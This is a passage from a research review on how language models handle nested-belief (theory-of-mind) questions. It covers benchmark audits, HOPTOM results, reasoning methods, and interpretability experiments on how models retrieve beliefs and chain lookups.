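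In a question with full effective order, no two layers of belief depend on the same event, but answering it may not require deep computation.

### Auditing the older tests

You et al. calculated the effective order of the highest-level questions in three tests with program-generated stories. ToMi (2019) has short stories with two or three people and two containers. ExploreToM (2025) generates its stories adversarially to make them difficult for models.

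| Test | Highest order | Questions audited | Mean effective order | Questions with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

In Hi-ToM, only three of the 120 order-4 questions have four separate supporting events. One or two events are enough to answer 89 of the questions. When the story contains no false claims, none of the questions reaches full effective order.

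In Hi-ToM, 54% of the missing layers occur because the added person shared the event that had already settled an outer layer. In another 33%, people had seen different parts of the story, but the object did not move in between, so the difference had no effect. The same cause explains most of the missing layers in ExploreToM. The rest come from a single claim that settles several beliefs at once.

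A separate problem is that different questions can have the same answer by coincidence. In 85% of Hi-ToM's order-4 questions, the right answer is also the object's actual location or the answer to a question that stops earlier in the same chain of beliefs.

Some of the labels are unreliable too. The released Hi-ToM data contains every question twice, once for each style of prompt, and You et al. found that 138 questions have different "correct" answers in the two copies, including 55 of the 120 questions at order 4. A model that always gives both copies the same answer can therefore score at most 77% at order 4, or 88.5% on the whole test.

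MoToMQA has no program logs, so You and colleagues used a language model to identify the supporting events, which makes this part of the audit less certain. The mean effective order rises only from 1.00 at level 2 to 2.00 at level 6. No statement exceeds 3, and none above level 3 has full effective order. Of the 21 true statements with three or more nested beliefs, ten repeat a nested mental state that the story states explicitly. A model can get these right by finding the sentence, so GPT-4's 93% at level 6 is weak evidence that it can handle nesting of order 3 or 4.

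### HOPTOM

You et al. then built their own test, HOPTOM, deciding who would know what before writing the stories. They started with ten plots involving, for example, secret observation, lies, inattention and news that arrives late. Each plot has ten variants with different names, objects and settings, and each variant is written as both a narrative and a dialogue, for a total of 200 texts.

Each text has five certified questions, one for each order from 1 to 5, all with full effective order. It also has four control questions of orders 2 to 5. In most controls, several layers depend on the same event. In the rest, every layer has its own event, but the answer is the same as the answer to a simpler question. The total is 1,000 certified questions and 800 controls. Models must answer in their own words.

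These are the results on the certified questions when the models answered directly:

| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
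| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The models got more than a quarter of the order-1 questions wrong, so nesting is not their only difficulty. These stories are harder to follow than Sally-Anne stories, even when the question is about only one person's belief.

Accuracy also falls unevenly. It is nearly the same at orders 2 and 3, and slightly higher at order 5 than at order 4. You and colleagues suggest that the design of the test explains the rise at order 5. In certified questions, each additional name leads to an earlier event, so the answer at order 5 is one of the first locations in the story. A model that just picks an early location will sometimes be right.

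The 200 questions at each order all come from the same ten plots, so they are not independent. A model that misunderstands one plot can get 20 of them wrong. The large drop in accuracy between orders 1 and 4 appears in all four models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between neighbouring orders may only reflect which plots the models misunderstood.

### When models write out their reasoning

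You et al. also tested several ways of letting the same four models reason before answering. In HOPTRACE, the most elaborate of these, the model only converts the story into records of who had access to what. An ordinary program then finds the latest record that supports each prefix and reads off the answer.

| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
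| Chain-of-thought prompt | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| Extended thinking | – | – | – | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| HOPTRACE with extended thinking | – | – | – | 83.2% | 85.8% |

The figures for direct answers cover narratives and dialogues, while those for chain-of-thought, RecToM and HOPTRACE without extended thinking cover only narratives. This difference probably matters little, because direct answers to certified questions average 39.7% over all orders on narratives alone and 40.7% on both formats, compared with 55.2% for chain-of-thought on narratives.

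Writing out the reasoning roughly doubles accuracy at order 4, and extended thinking triples it. But models using chain-of-thought still got most order-4 questions wrong. This suggests that a lack of sequential steps isn't the whole problem, since five names don't require many steps.

The remaining difficulty is largely in understanding the story. On a sample of 90 questions, HOPTRACE got 73.1% right with the models' own records and 100% with correct ones. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the program applies the same rules that define the correct answers, but it means that all the errors in this sample came from the records.

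Some models also have difficulty using the records. You et al. replaced the program with the model itself, which had to apply the same rules to the records it had written. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, but accuracy across certified and control questions combined dropped to 34.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 29.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

RecToM, by Lei and colleagues, cuts the story down to one person's version at a time. It uses 32 model calls per story on average and about 39 times as many tokens as HOPTRACE, but does only slightly better than ordinary chain-of-thought at orders 4 and 5. DEL-ToM also has the model write out belief updates one by one. It generates several candidate sequences and uses a verifier, trained on examples from a dynamic epistemic logic simulator, to pick the best.

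### How far to trust the direct scores

All four closed models could have used hidden reasoning, but the concern is greatest for GPT-6 Sol because a chain-of-thought prompt raised its accuracy on certified narrative questions by only 2.6 points, from 55.4% to 58.0%, while Claude Opus 5.5 gained 24.4 points. GPT-6 Sol may be better at answering directly, or it may already have been using hidden reasoning without the prompt.

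One model's accuracy also depends heavily on the form of the question. You et al. asked the 900 narrative questions again with seven options each, one of which was "I don't know".

| Model | Own words | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% |

Hints from the options and the chance to eliminate wrong answers probably don't explain by themselves why Claude Opus 5.5 rises from 34% to 92% when given options. The wrong options are other states from the same story, and having options barely helps GPT-6 Sol. The list of options may have led Claude to reason before answering, or the open format may have made it give poor answers to questions it could have worked out. The published scores don't show whether either explanation is right. Until the cause is known, Claude's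 16.0% at order 4 is a result for one question format, not a limit on what the model can do.

The human results are even harder to interpret. Twenty people from a Chinese online survey panel read three of the HOPTOM stories and answered all 27 questions without being able to look back at the text. Each figure below is based on 60 answers. The control figures for orders 3 and 5 are calculated from the published averages.

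| Questions | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Controls | – | 76.7% | 55.0% | 41.7% | 11.7% |

At order 4, people got six times as many controls right as certified questions. This fits the idea that shared events and coinciding answers make nominally deep questions easier. On the certified questions, people did much worse at order 2 than at order 3, and so did Claude and Gemini to a lesser extent. This suggests that some order-2 questions are unusually tricky.

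The models had access to the whole text while answering, but the participants had to remember it, so the results don't show that humans are worse than models at order 4. In MoToMQA, letting people see the story while they answered made no significant difference, but those stories are short and each person judged only one statement. Nobody has yet tested people on HOPTOM with the text in view.

### Models with thinking switched off

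We can be more confident about the two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, because You and colleagues ran them on their own hardware with thinking disabled. They also divided the questions by whether a shortcut leads to the right answer. A question is shortcut-solvable if the correct answer is the same as at least one of these:

- the answer to a shorter prefix of the question
- what the first or the last person named believes
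- the actual state of affairs

All other questions are shortcut-resistant.

| Questions | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,800 questions | 33.2% | 25.3% |
| Certified, order 2 and above, shortcut-solvable | 64% | 56% |
| Certified, order 2 and above, shortcut-resistant | 10% | 10% |

Ten per cent is below the roughly 17% a model would get by picking at random from the six options in the multiple-choice version, one correct location and five wrong ones. So the models prefer certain wrong answers rather than guessing at random, and shortcut-resistant questions are exactly those where these answers are never right.

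At order 4, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's are correct answers to a prefix of the question. For example, a model asked where Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the ball is might report where Anne thinks Bob thinks it is. At order 2, most errors give the last person's own belief instead. Experiments on the models' attention link the prefix errors to the wrong paragraph of the story.

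These are the clearest results on direct answers to nested questions. They suggest that both models mostly fail when they cannot take a shortcut, but they don't show that one forward pass is too shallow. When the same models wrote records for HOPTRACE, accuracy on shortcut-resistant questions rose to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen3. Qwen3 gained less partly because its records often left out who was watching whom, which is an error in reading the story.

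*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three smaller open models on Hi-ToM by comparing the probabilities of the 15 options, so the models wrote no reasoning before answering. Llama-3.1-8B got 41.4%, Qwen-2.5-7B 40.7% and GPT-oss-20B 32.6%. These scores combine orders 0 to 4, so we can't tell from them at which order accuracy falls.

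Saxena and colleagues also showed the models up to four other questions about the same story with their correct answers. This raised the accuracy of Llama and Qwen to about 60%, still without written reasoning. The models may have learned from the examples how the questions work, but the examples also reveal facts about the story and could help the models narrow down the 15 options.

### Following the events

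If models often fail because they lose track of the story, giving them a reliable account of what happened should help. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* with the PDDL-Mind method. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation that describes each action by what must be true before it and what it changes.

PDDL-Mind works in four steps:

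1. A language model translates the opening situation into the notation.
2. It translates the story into a list of actions, such as moving, opening a container or telling someone something.
3. A program carries out the actions one by one, skips any that are impossible, and keeps a record of the resulting states.
4. The language model reads this record and answers the question with a chain-of-thought.

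The table shows GPT-4o's results on two tests. The questions in MMToM-QA are about the beliefs and goals of one person in a household, and those in MuMa-ToM are about several people who act and talk.

| What GPT-4o works from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| A list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| A list of actions and the checked states | 88.3% | 88.8% |
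| Human accuracy | 82.5% | 93.5% |

On FanToM, a test based on conversations that people join and leave, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 78.5%. Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly measure how well models parse a story and track its states, and much less how well they reason about beliefs. They also examined 40 of the remaining errors on MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM, and found that 13 came from a faulty record and 27 from mistakes in reasoning about beliefs or about what someone would have done otherwise.

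Tracking events partly overlaps with reasoning about beliefs. PDDL-Mind's record includes which objects each person has seen and which remarks they have heard. In a simple false-belief story, that is most of what we need to work out a person's belief. Some of the gain that Yi and colleagues attribute to state tracking therefore comes from help with the beliefs themselves.

The tests also involve little nesting. FanToM stops at order 2, and MMToM-QA follows only one person. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning in every condition, so the experiment doesn't measure what a model tracks within one forward pass. It does show that a model can fail a theory-of-mind test for reasons that have little to do with the order of belief in the question. The errors at order 1 of HOPTOM suggest the same.

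### Small networks that have only seen order 1

Researchers can separate nesting from the other difficulties by training a network until it answers order-1 questions almost perfectly, then testing it on higher orders. Wang and Wang (2025) did this with small transformers in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*. They trained each network on more than a million Sally-Anne stories with order-1 questions and no other text, and had it answer directly.

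The networks have the same design as Meta's LLaMA models and range from 80 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Wang and Wang describe their main network, which has about 370 million parameters, as having 16 layers with 24 attention heads each in one place and 24 layers with 16 heads each in another. The second description is probably right, because the network's width of 1,024 doesn't divide evenly among 24 heads and 24 layers fit the parameter count better. Either way, the network has many more layers than its order-3 questions should need.

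The main network got nearly all order-1 questions right. In stories with three containers, its accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 78.7% at order 2 and from 45.7% to 69.3% at order 3, depending on the number of people and how often they were in the room together. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time in these stories. Wang and Wang take the results as evidence that networks can generalise to higher orders on their own.

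A simple shortcut explains much of this result. In these stories, each person moves the object and then leaves for good, so the answer to an order-1 question appears in the sentence just before that person's exit, and the network can find it without learning who saw whom. When the question is "where does Anne think Bob thinks it is?", the correct answer is Bob's own belief if Anne was still there when Bob left, and Anne's own belief otherwise.

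Suppose a network ignores Bob and always gives Anne's belief. With n people, q containers and m pairs in which one person saw the other leave, it is wrong only if Anne saw Bob leave and the two have different beliefs. Its expected accuracy is

1 − m/(n(n − 1)) · (1 − 1/q)

With four people, four such pairs and three containers, the shortcut's accuracy is 1 − 4/12 · 2/3 ≈ 78%, and the trained network reached 78.7%. With six people and nine pairs, the shortcut reaches 80%, but the network reached only 55.8%. In all six settings with three containers, the network did about as well as the shortcut or worse.

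The shortcut of answering with the first person's own belief is less useful at order 3, where it is right in 12 of the 25 possible ways three people can have seen each other leave. The largest network got more than 80% at both orders, and this shortcut alone is unlikely to explain its score at order 3. Larger networks may therefore have learned something about who saw whom, even though nothing in their training required it. Finding out would require testing them on questions where no single person's belief is the correct answer by default, as You and colleagues did for Gemma and Qwen3.

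## How models retrieve nested beliefs inside their layers

A model may reach a correct answer through a shortcut, so researchers can't infer from accuracy how it found the answer. To learn that, they change something inside the model while it is answering and check whether the answer changes.

### Two ways to intervene

In activation patching, an experimenter runs the same model on two slightly different texts and copies the list of numbers at one position after a certain layer in one run over the corresponding list in the other. If the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts, the copied list probably carried the hypothesized information. A patch has an effect only after the information has reached that position and before the model has finished using it there, so patching each layer in turn shows roughly when the model uses it.

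Experimenters can also block attention so that some positions can't read part of the text. For HOPTOM questions, You et al. hid one paragraph at a time from the question and answer tokens and measured, in nats, how much less likely the model's original answer became. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

### Bob, Carla and the coffee

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) uses patching to trace how three language models answer belief questions. In its main example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other did. If we ask what each of them believes the cup contains, the answer is "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob.

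The models label each character, container and drink with an ordering ID, which records only whether it came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each number 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each number 2.

A lookback uses two copies of such a label. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is content that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. Attention matches the pointer with the address and copies the payload to the later token. This is useful when the question follows the story, because the model processes the story without information about which details the question will require.

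Answering the question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks:

1. In the binding lookback, the token "coffee" holds the address "character 2, container 2" and the payload "drink 2". The question names Carla and the cup, so the last token receives the pointer "character 2, container 2". Attention matches them and brings back "drink 2".
2. In the answer lookback, "drink 2" is the pointer. It matches an address at the token "coffee", and attention brings back the word itself.

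The second lookback needs the result of the first, so even this order-1 question takes two dependent lookups.

The best evidence for the answer lookback is a patch that produces an answer wrong for both stories. In a second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, their main model, copying at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". Carla's drink is drink 1 in the tea story, and drink 1 in the coffee story is beer, so the patch must have carried over the drink's number and not its name. After layer 56, the same patch gave "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, because by then the last token holds the word.

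To test the binding lookback, the researchers swapped the order of the two sentences in the coffee story, so that coffee became drink 1 and beer drink 2. They then copied the model's activations at "beer" and "coffee" onto the same words in the original story. This swapped only the words' ordering IDs, and the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

Another experiment patched the names and containers instead. If the model copies their ordering IDs to both the address and the pointer, changing the IDs at the source should change both copies, which would still match. The answer should therefore stay the same unless the addresses are held fixed. As predicted, Prakash and colleagues found that the answer changed, at layers 20 to 34, only when they also froze the numbers at the drinks.

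### When Bob can see Carla

Some of the stories also state who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, he believes that the cup contains coffee even though he never touched it, and the model has to use the statement about what Bob can see to infer his belief.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a visibility lookback when a story says who can see whom. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence that gives this information. One copy of the ID stays there as an address, and later tokens receive another copy as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, the later tokens retrieve information about the observed person.

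They tested this by patching from a story where one person can see the other into a story where neither can. Patching the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink at layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens had this effect only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places did. This is what we would expect if the lookback happens there, since patching only one place leaves a pointer that doesn't match its address.

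The payload seems to be the ordering ID of the observed person. With only two characters, the experiments could not establish this.

The table shows the order of events in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

| Layers | Position | What the patches located |
|---|---|---|
| 10–23 | Visibility sentence | The visibility ID |
| 24–31 | Question and answer tokens | The visibility lookback |
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Their ordering IDs |
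| 33–38 | Drinks | Addresses and payloads for the binding lookback |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ordering ID of the right drink |
| 52–56 | Last token | The answer lookback |
| After 56 | Last token | The answer itself |

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same mechanism. Prakash and colleagues chose all three models because they got more than 80% of the questions right both with and without visibility sentences. Many smaller models did much worse. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, got 35% right without visibility sentences and 9% with them. All the patching experiments used stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes.

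### Only order 1

Every question about these restaurant stories has order 1. The visibility lookback helps determine what Bob believes about the cup, but no question is about what Bob believes Carla believes about it. The stories also contain no false beliefs, because each character fills a different container and nothing changes afterwards. A character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it.

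Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, a set of more varied stories that do include false beliefs. The answer's ordering ID appeared at the last token in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59, similar to the layers for the restaurant stories. However, the model encoded this kind of information in different parts of its activation vector than it did for those stories. BigToM also lacks the matched pairs of stories needed for many of the patches, and Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

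When the stories had three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models still answered well if no character could see another, and patching confirmed the same two lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. None of the models could answer reliably when the stories also said who could see whom. This is a problem for extending the mechanism to nested beliefs, which depend on who saw whom and usually involve more people.

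Prakash and colleagues conclude in the slides for their conference talk, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, that the models appear to follow a coherent algorithm instead of relying on memorization. The "beer" result supports this for the restaurant stories, but it doesn't show how a model handles a belief about another belief.

### Which paragraph the answer depends on

The HOPTOM experiments by You et al. cover higher orders of nested belief in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, the two open-weight models that answered with thinking switched off.

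In the kitchen story, move 1 determines the answer to the full question, "Where does Anne think Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the ball is?", and moves 5, 3 and 2 determine the answers to its shorter prefixes. You et al. would call the paragraph that describes move 1 the deciding paragraph.

When the models answered HOPTOM questions correctly, hiding the deciding paragraph had by far the largest effect.

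| Hidden from the question and answer tokens | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The deciding paragraph | 16.7 nats | 12.1 nats |
| One paragraph that settles a shorter prefix | 0.5 nats | 0.2 nats |
| All paragraphs that settle shorter prefixes | 1.2 nats | 0.25 nats |
| The same number of random paragraphs | 0.06 nats | 0.02 nats |

A loss of 12.1 nats makes the answer about 180,000 times less likely, and a loss of 16.7 nats makes it about 18 million times less likely. At every effective order, only about one paragraph per answer had an effect of more than 1 nat.

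You and colleagues also examined wrong answers that repeat the answer to a shorter prefix, 214 from Gemma and 187 from Qwen3. Hiding the paragraph that determines the answer to the shorter prefix had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen3's, with average losses of 12.6 and 11.2 nats. Hiding the paragraph that should have determined the correct answer caused losses of only 0.01 and 0.13 nats.

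These large effects are partly expected. If a model answers "drawer", hiding the paragraph where the ball goes into the drawer usually removes the word the model needs to copy. The experiment shows which paragraph the answer came from, but not how the model chose it.

Finding the right paragraph doesn't require nested reasoning either. If Dan had left for good after move 1, that move would determine the answer to both the order-4 question and the simpler question of what Dan thinks. A model that tracked only Dan would then read the same paragraph and answer correctly. Both models rarely succeeded without a shortcut, so they probably got many of their correct answers this way.

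Giving the models seven answer options made their answers depend less on the story. Accuracy across all questions rose from 33% to 45% for Gemma and from 25% to 37% for Qwen3. The deciding paragraph was still the most influential one in about three quarters of correct answers, but hiding it had an effect of only 9.0 nats for Gemma and 4.0 for Qwen3, and only about 1 nat for Qwen3 at order 5. You et al. suggest that the models reach some of these answers by eliminating wrong options, so a higher multiple-choice score doesn't necessarily mean that they track beliefs better.

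They also hid paragraphs from models that were writing records for HOPTRACE, the method in which a program works out the nested answer. About half of the records depended on a single paragraph. The record the program chose depended on the deciding paragraph in 89% of cases when the final answer was right and in 13–26% when it was wrong. Many of the remaining errors therefore began in the records.

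### One search or a chain of lookups?

A model could answer the kitchen question with a single lookup that uses all four names at once as its key, like the attention head described earlier that lowers a move's score for each person who missed it. Or it could do a chain of lookups, first finding what Anne thinks, then what she thinks Bob thinks, and so on, with each result determining the next lookup.

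The intermediate paragraphs have little effect, which is consistent with a single search. In a single search, move 1 would still get the highest score if we hid moves 5, 3 and 2, because hiding them only removes competitors. A chain that had to go through move 5 to reach move 3 would probably break. But a chain that narrowed down the story one person at a time, as in the method by Lei and colleagues, would still end at move 1.

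You and colleagues looked for a chain more directly. They took pairs of order-3 questions that differ in one name, such as "Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks" and "Anne thinks Dan thinks Carol thinks", patched each token of the question at each layer, and counted how often the answer changed.

Information about the changed name moved straight from that name to the last token, at similar layers whether the name came first, second or third. Patching the other names had little effect. These results favour a single search. If the model had built up the nested belief along the question, information about Anne should have passed through Bob's name and then Carol's. If it had taken in one name at a time at the last token, the names should have arrived at different layers.

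You et al. state that these experiments do not rule out intermediate nested representations, such as an internal record of where Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is. They don't explain why, but they report one exception to the general pattern. When the first name changed, patching the later names had a weak effect, so some information about the first person reaches the later names.

The model could still resolve the nesting step by step in other ways that patching might miss. Information about all the names could reach the last token together and then be used one name at a time in later layers. The model could also store the same intermediate result at several positions, so that patching one of them wouldn't change the answer. It might also compute part of the nesting while processing the story, for example by storing the fact that Anne saw Bob leave, and patching the question wouldn't reveal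 this.

The errors don't show whether the models trace a chain back step by step or run a single search. Suppose a model's search gives Carol and Dan too little weight. In the kitchen story, the search then picks move 3, the last move that Anne and Bob saw together, and the model answers "drawer". A chain that stops after Bob gives the same answer and depends on the same paragraph. You et al. describe the models as stopping short while tracing the chain back, but a single search with an incomplete key would look the same in their data.

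A patch like the one that produced "beer" could distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter would need two stories chosen so that copying only the intermediate result (where Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is) from one into the other would lead to a final answer that is wrong for both original stories. If a patch at some layer produced that answer, it would be strong evidence for a chain.

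### Looking up facts in order

Researchers have looked more closely for intermediate results when models answer questions about facts learned in training. In the question "What is the capital of the country where the Leaning Tower of Pisa stands?", the first hop leads from the tower to Italy, called the bridge entity, and the second leads from Italy to Rome.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models often fail at such questions because they finish the first step too late. According to the summary in *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model works out "Italy" at the position of the tower's name, and this result then has to reach the last token for the second hop. If it arrives after the layers that could look up Italy's capital, the model can fail even though it knows both facts. The evidence is that accuracy on multi-hop questions improves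 with back-patching, in which the experimenter copies numbers from a later layer into an earlier one so that the information passes through the intervening layers again.

It is unclear how far this explanation applies to beliefs. A model stores the capital of Italy in the weights of particular layers, but every layer can read a story's events from the text through attention. Timing could still matter, because a lookback can't work until its pointer and address exist. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer to an order-1 question appears only around layer 56, which leaves 24 layers for any lookup that needs the answer itself. But the last token already has the drink's ordering ID at layer 34. If that were enough to start the next lookup, the model would have 46 layers left for a nested question.

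Liu and colleagues question whether hops happen in order. They used Patchscopes to test GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B on questions with two to four hops. This method copies the numbers from one position at a given layer into a different prompt that gets the model to describe them in words. If the description mentions Italy, the numbers at that layer presumably contained information about Italy.

If the model resolves the hops in order, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on questions it answered correctly. The middle columns give the average earliest layer at which each entity was readable.

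| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject's name | Final answer, at the last token | Questions where the answer was readable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues use "layer-order inversion" to describe cases where the answer is readable before the bridge entity. At two hops, more than a third of individual questions show it, so their statement that they observed none is true only of the averages. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity was readable before the answer on average, even at four hops.

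They propose that the inversion occurs because early layers recall a broad set of related facts, and attention in later layers extracts the answer from them. The words of a question can bring up a likely answer before the model has worked out the bridge entity. On this view, back-patching helps because it strengthens the early recall, so its success doesn't prove that the second hop happened too late.

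Caution is needed because Patchscopes can produce common names, such as countries and cities, by chance when it reads early layers. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of descriptions across the whole dataset least similar to their questions, the answer's average lead at four hops in Llama3-8B shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. The model also may not use an answer that Patchscopes can read. Disrupting the last few tokens in early layers affected Llama3-8B's answers much less than disrupting the subject's name, even though the inversion is clearest in this model.

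A model's early layers can rely less on recall to answer a belief question about a newly written story. "Pisa" and "capital" may be enough to suggest Rome, but nothing in the training data connects Dan with the basket. The model could still guess among the few places in the story, so if researchers can read the right place from an early layer, they also need to show that changing it there changes the answer.

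## How many dependent steps models take without writing them down

Tests of nested belief rarely control how many dependent steps an answer takes, so we can't use them to measure how many a model can do in one forward pass. Researchers can measure this better with artificial tasks in which they set the number of steps. The results range from barely two lookups to products of about 110 elements. Much of this spread comes from the kind of step and how the model learned it, not from the number of layers.

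### Products of rearrangements

He and colleagues trained small transformers on the word problem of A5, which involves multiplying a list of even rearrangements of five cups. The networks had 2, 4 or 8 layers and took up to 256 random rearrangements as input, one per token. Networks without a chain of thought had to answer in a single pass, but training helped them a lot because the target at every position was the product of all the rearrangements so far.

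He and colleagues then checked how far into a list each network computed this running product correctly. On long lists, that distance settled at a value that depended on the number of layers.

| Layers | Elements tracked | Rounds needed to combine that many in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 3 |
| 4 | about 30 | 5 |
| 8 | about 110 | 7 |

A network could track 110 elements in seven rounds instead of 110 consecutive steps by repeatedly combining neighbours in pairs, since 2^7 = 128. The accuracy figures don't show which method the networks use, but the number of elements they can track grew more slowly than pairing would allow. It grew less than fourfold from four layers to eight, when it would have grown 16-fold if each extra layer added a round.

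Networks that learned to write down the running product after every element got every list right, up to 128 elements. Networks trained to write only every k-th product, so that each step had to multiply k elements at once, did no better than guessing. For small k, a lack of layers can't be the reason, because a four-layer network can track about 30 elements without a chain. These networks probably failed to learn the step, since their training gave them fewer intermediate products to learn from.

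Language models do much worse when the same problem is given in words. He et al. gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the starting orientation of an object and a list of 4 to 16 rotations. The prompt also listed how each rotation changes each of the 60 possible orientations. With its full chain-of-thought, Qwen3-32B named the right final orientation in 62% of cases with four rotations and 29% with eight. When the models had to answer immediately, none got more than 3% right, however many rotations there were, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Chains-of-thought shorter than 512 tokens didn't help either.

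These failures do not show that Qwen3-32B is unable to take four dependent steps. The models failed just as badly when the rotations came from the two groups that a shallow circuit can handle, including simple turns of a dial. A two-layer network trained on the task can multiply eight elements of A5. Reading the prompt is also hard, since four different rotations come with 240 table entries, and more than a third of these puzzles went unsolved even with a full chain of thought.

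### Finding a path in one pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star-shaped graphs, with several branches of equal length extending from a centre. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then names the centre and the end of one branch. The model has to name the first node on the path from the centre to that end.

Suppose the centre is 5 and the branches are 5–8–2–9, 5–4–7–1 and 5–6–3–0. If the target is 9, we look up its neighbour, 2, and then the other neighbour of 2, which is 8. Since 8 is next to the centre, it is the answer. The branches look alike near the centre, so we can't tell which one leads to 9 by looking only there.

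Xu and colleagues say this graph has depth 3 because three connections separate the centre from the target. A graph of depth m takes m − 1 hops, or lookups, because the search can stop one node before the centre.

Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned larger models, which means training existing models further on this task. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it only the correct final answer to learn from. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so they put solved examples in its prompt and set its reasoning effort to "none". All the models had to answer with a single node.

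| Model | Greatest depth above chance | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (8 layers) | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples | 7 | 6 |

A depth counts as reached if the model clearly beats guessing for at least one number of branches, which is a low bar. To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, Xu and colleagues rescale accuracy to a skill score:

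skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of branches, and scores range from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. With examples, GPT-5.4 scored between 0.70 and 0.92 at depth 5 and between 0.36 and 0.76 at depth 6. Its ability was still detectable at depth 7, but it did not handle that depth reliably. Both OpenAI models answered only 100 test questions per setting.

### Discovering a method and carrying it out

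A trained model can handle deeper graphs than it can learn from directly. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o learned nothing useful from graphs of depth 6, but after training on depth 5 they beat guessing on deeper graphs. Xu and colleagues give the limit as depth 8 in their summary, but they also report that GPT-4o stayed above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would put the limit at 9.

This is probably because training on final answers gives no partial credit. A model that traces a path back three nodes instead of four lands on the wrong node, and its answer is no better than a guess, so it has to learn the whole method at once. After that, a deeper graph only requires repeating the same step.

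The training curves fit this account. A model first learns to name any node next to the centre, which is right one time in k on a graph with k branches. Then its accuracy either jumps to nearly 100% or stays where it is while the model memorises the training graphs. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B mastered graphs with four or five branches but remained at chance on graphs with two, three or ten. A graph with two branches doesn't require more steps than one with four, so the failure with two branches must have been a failure of learning.

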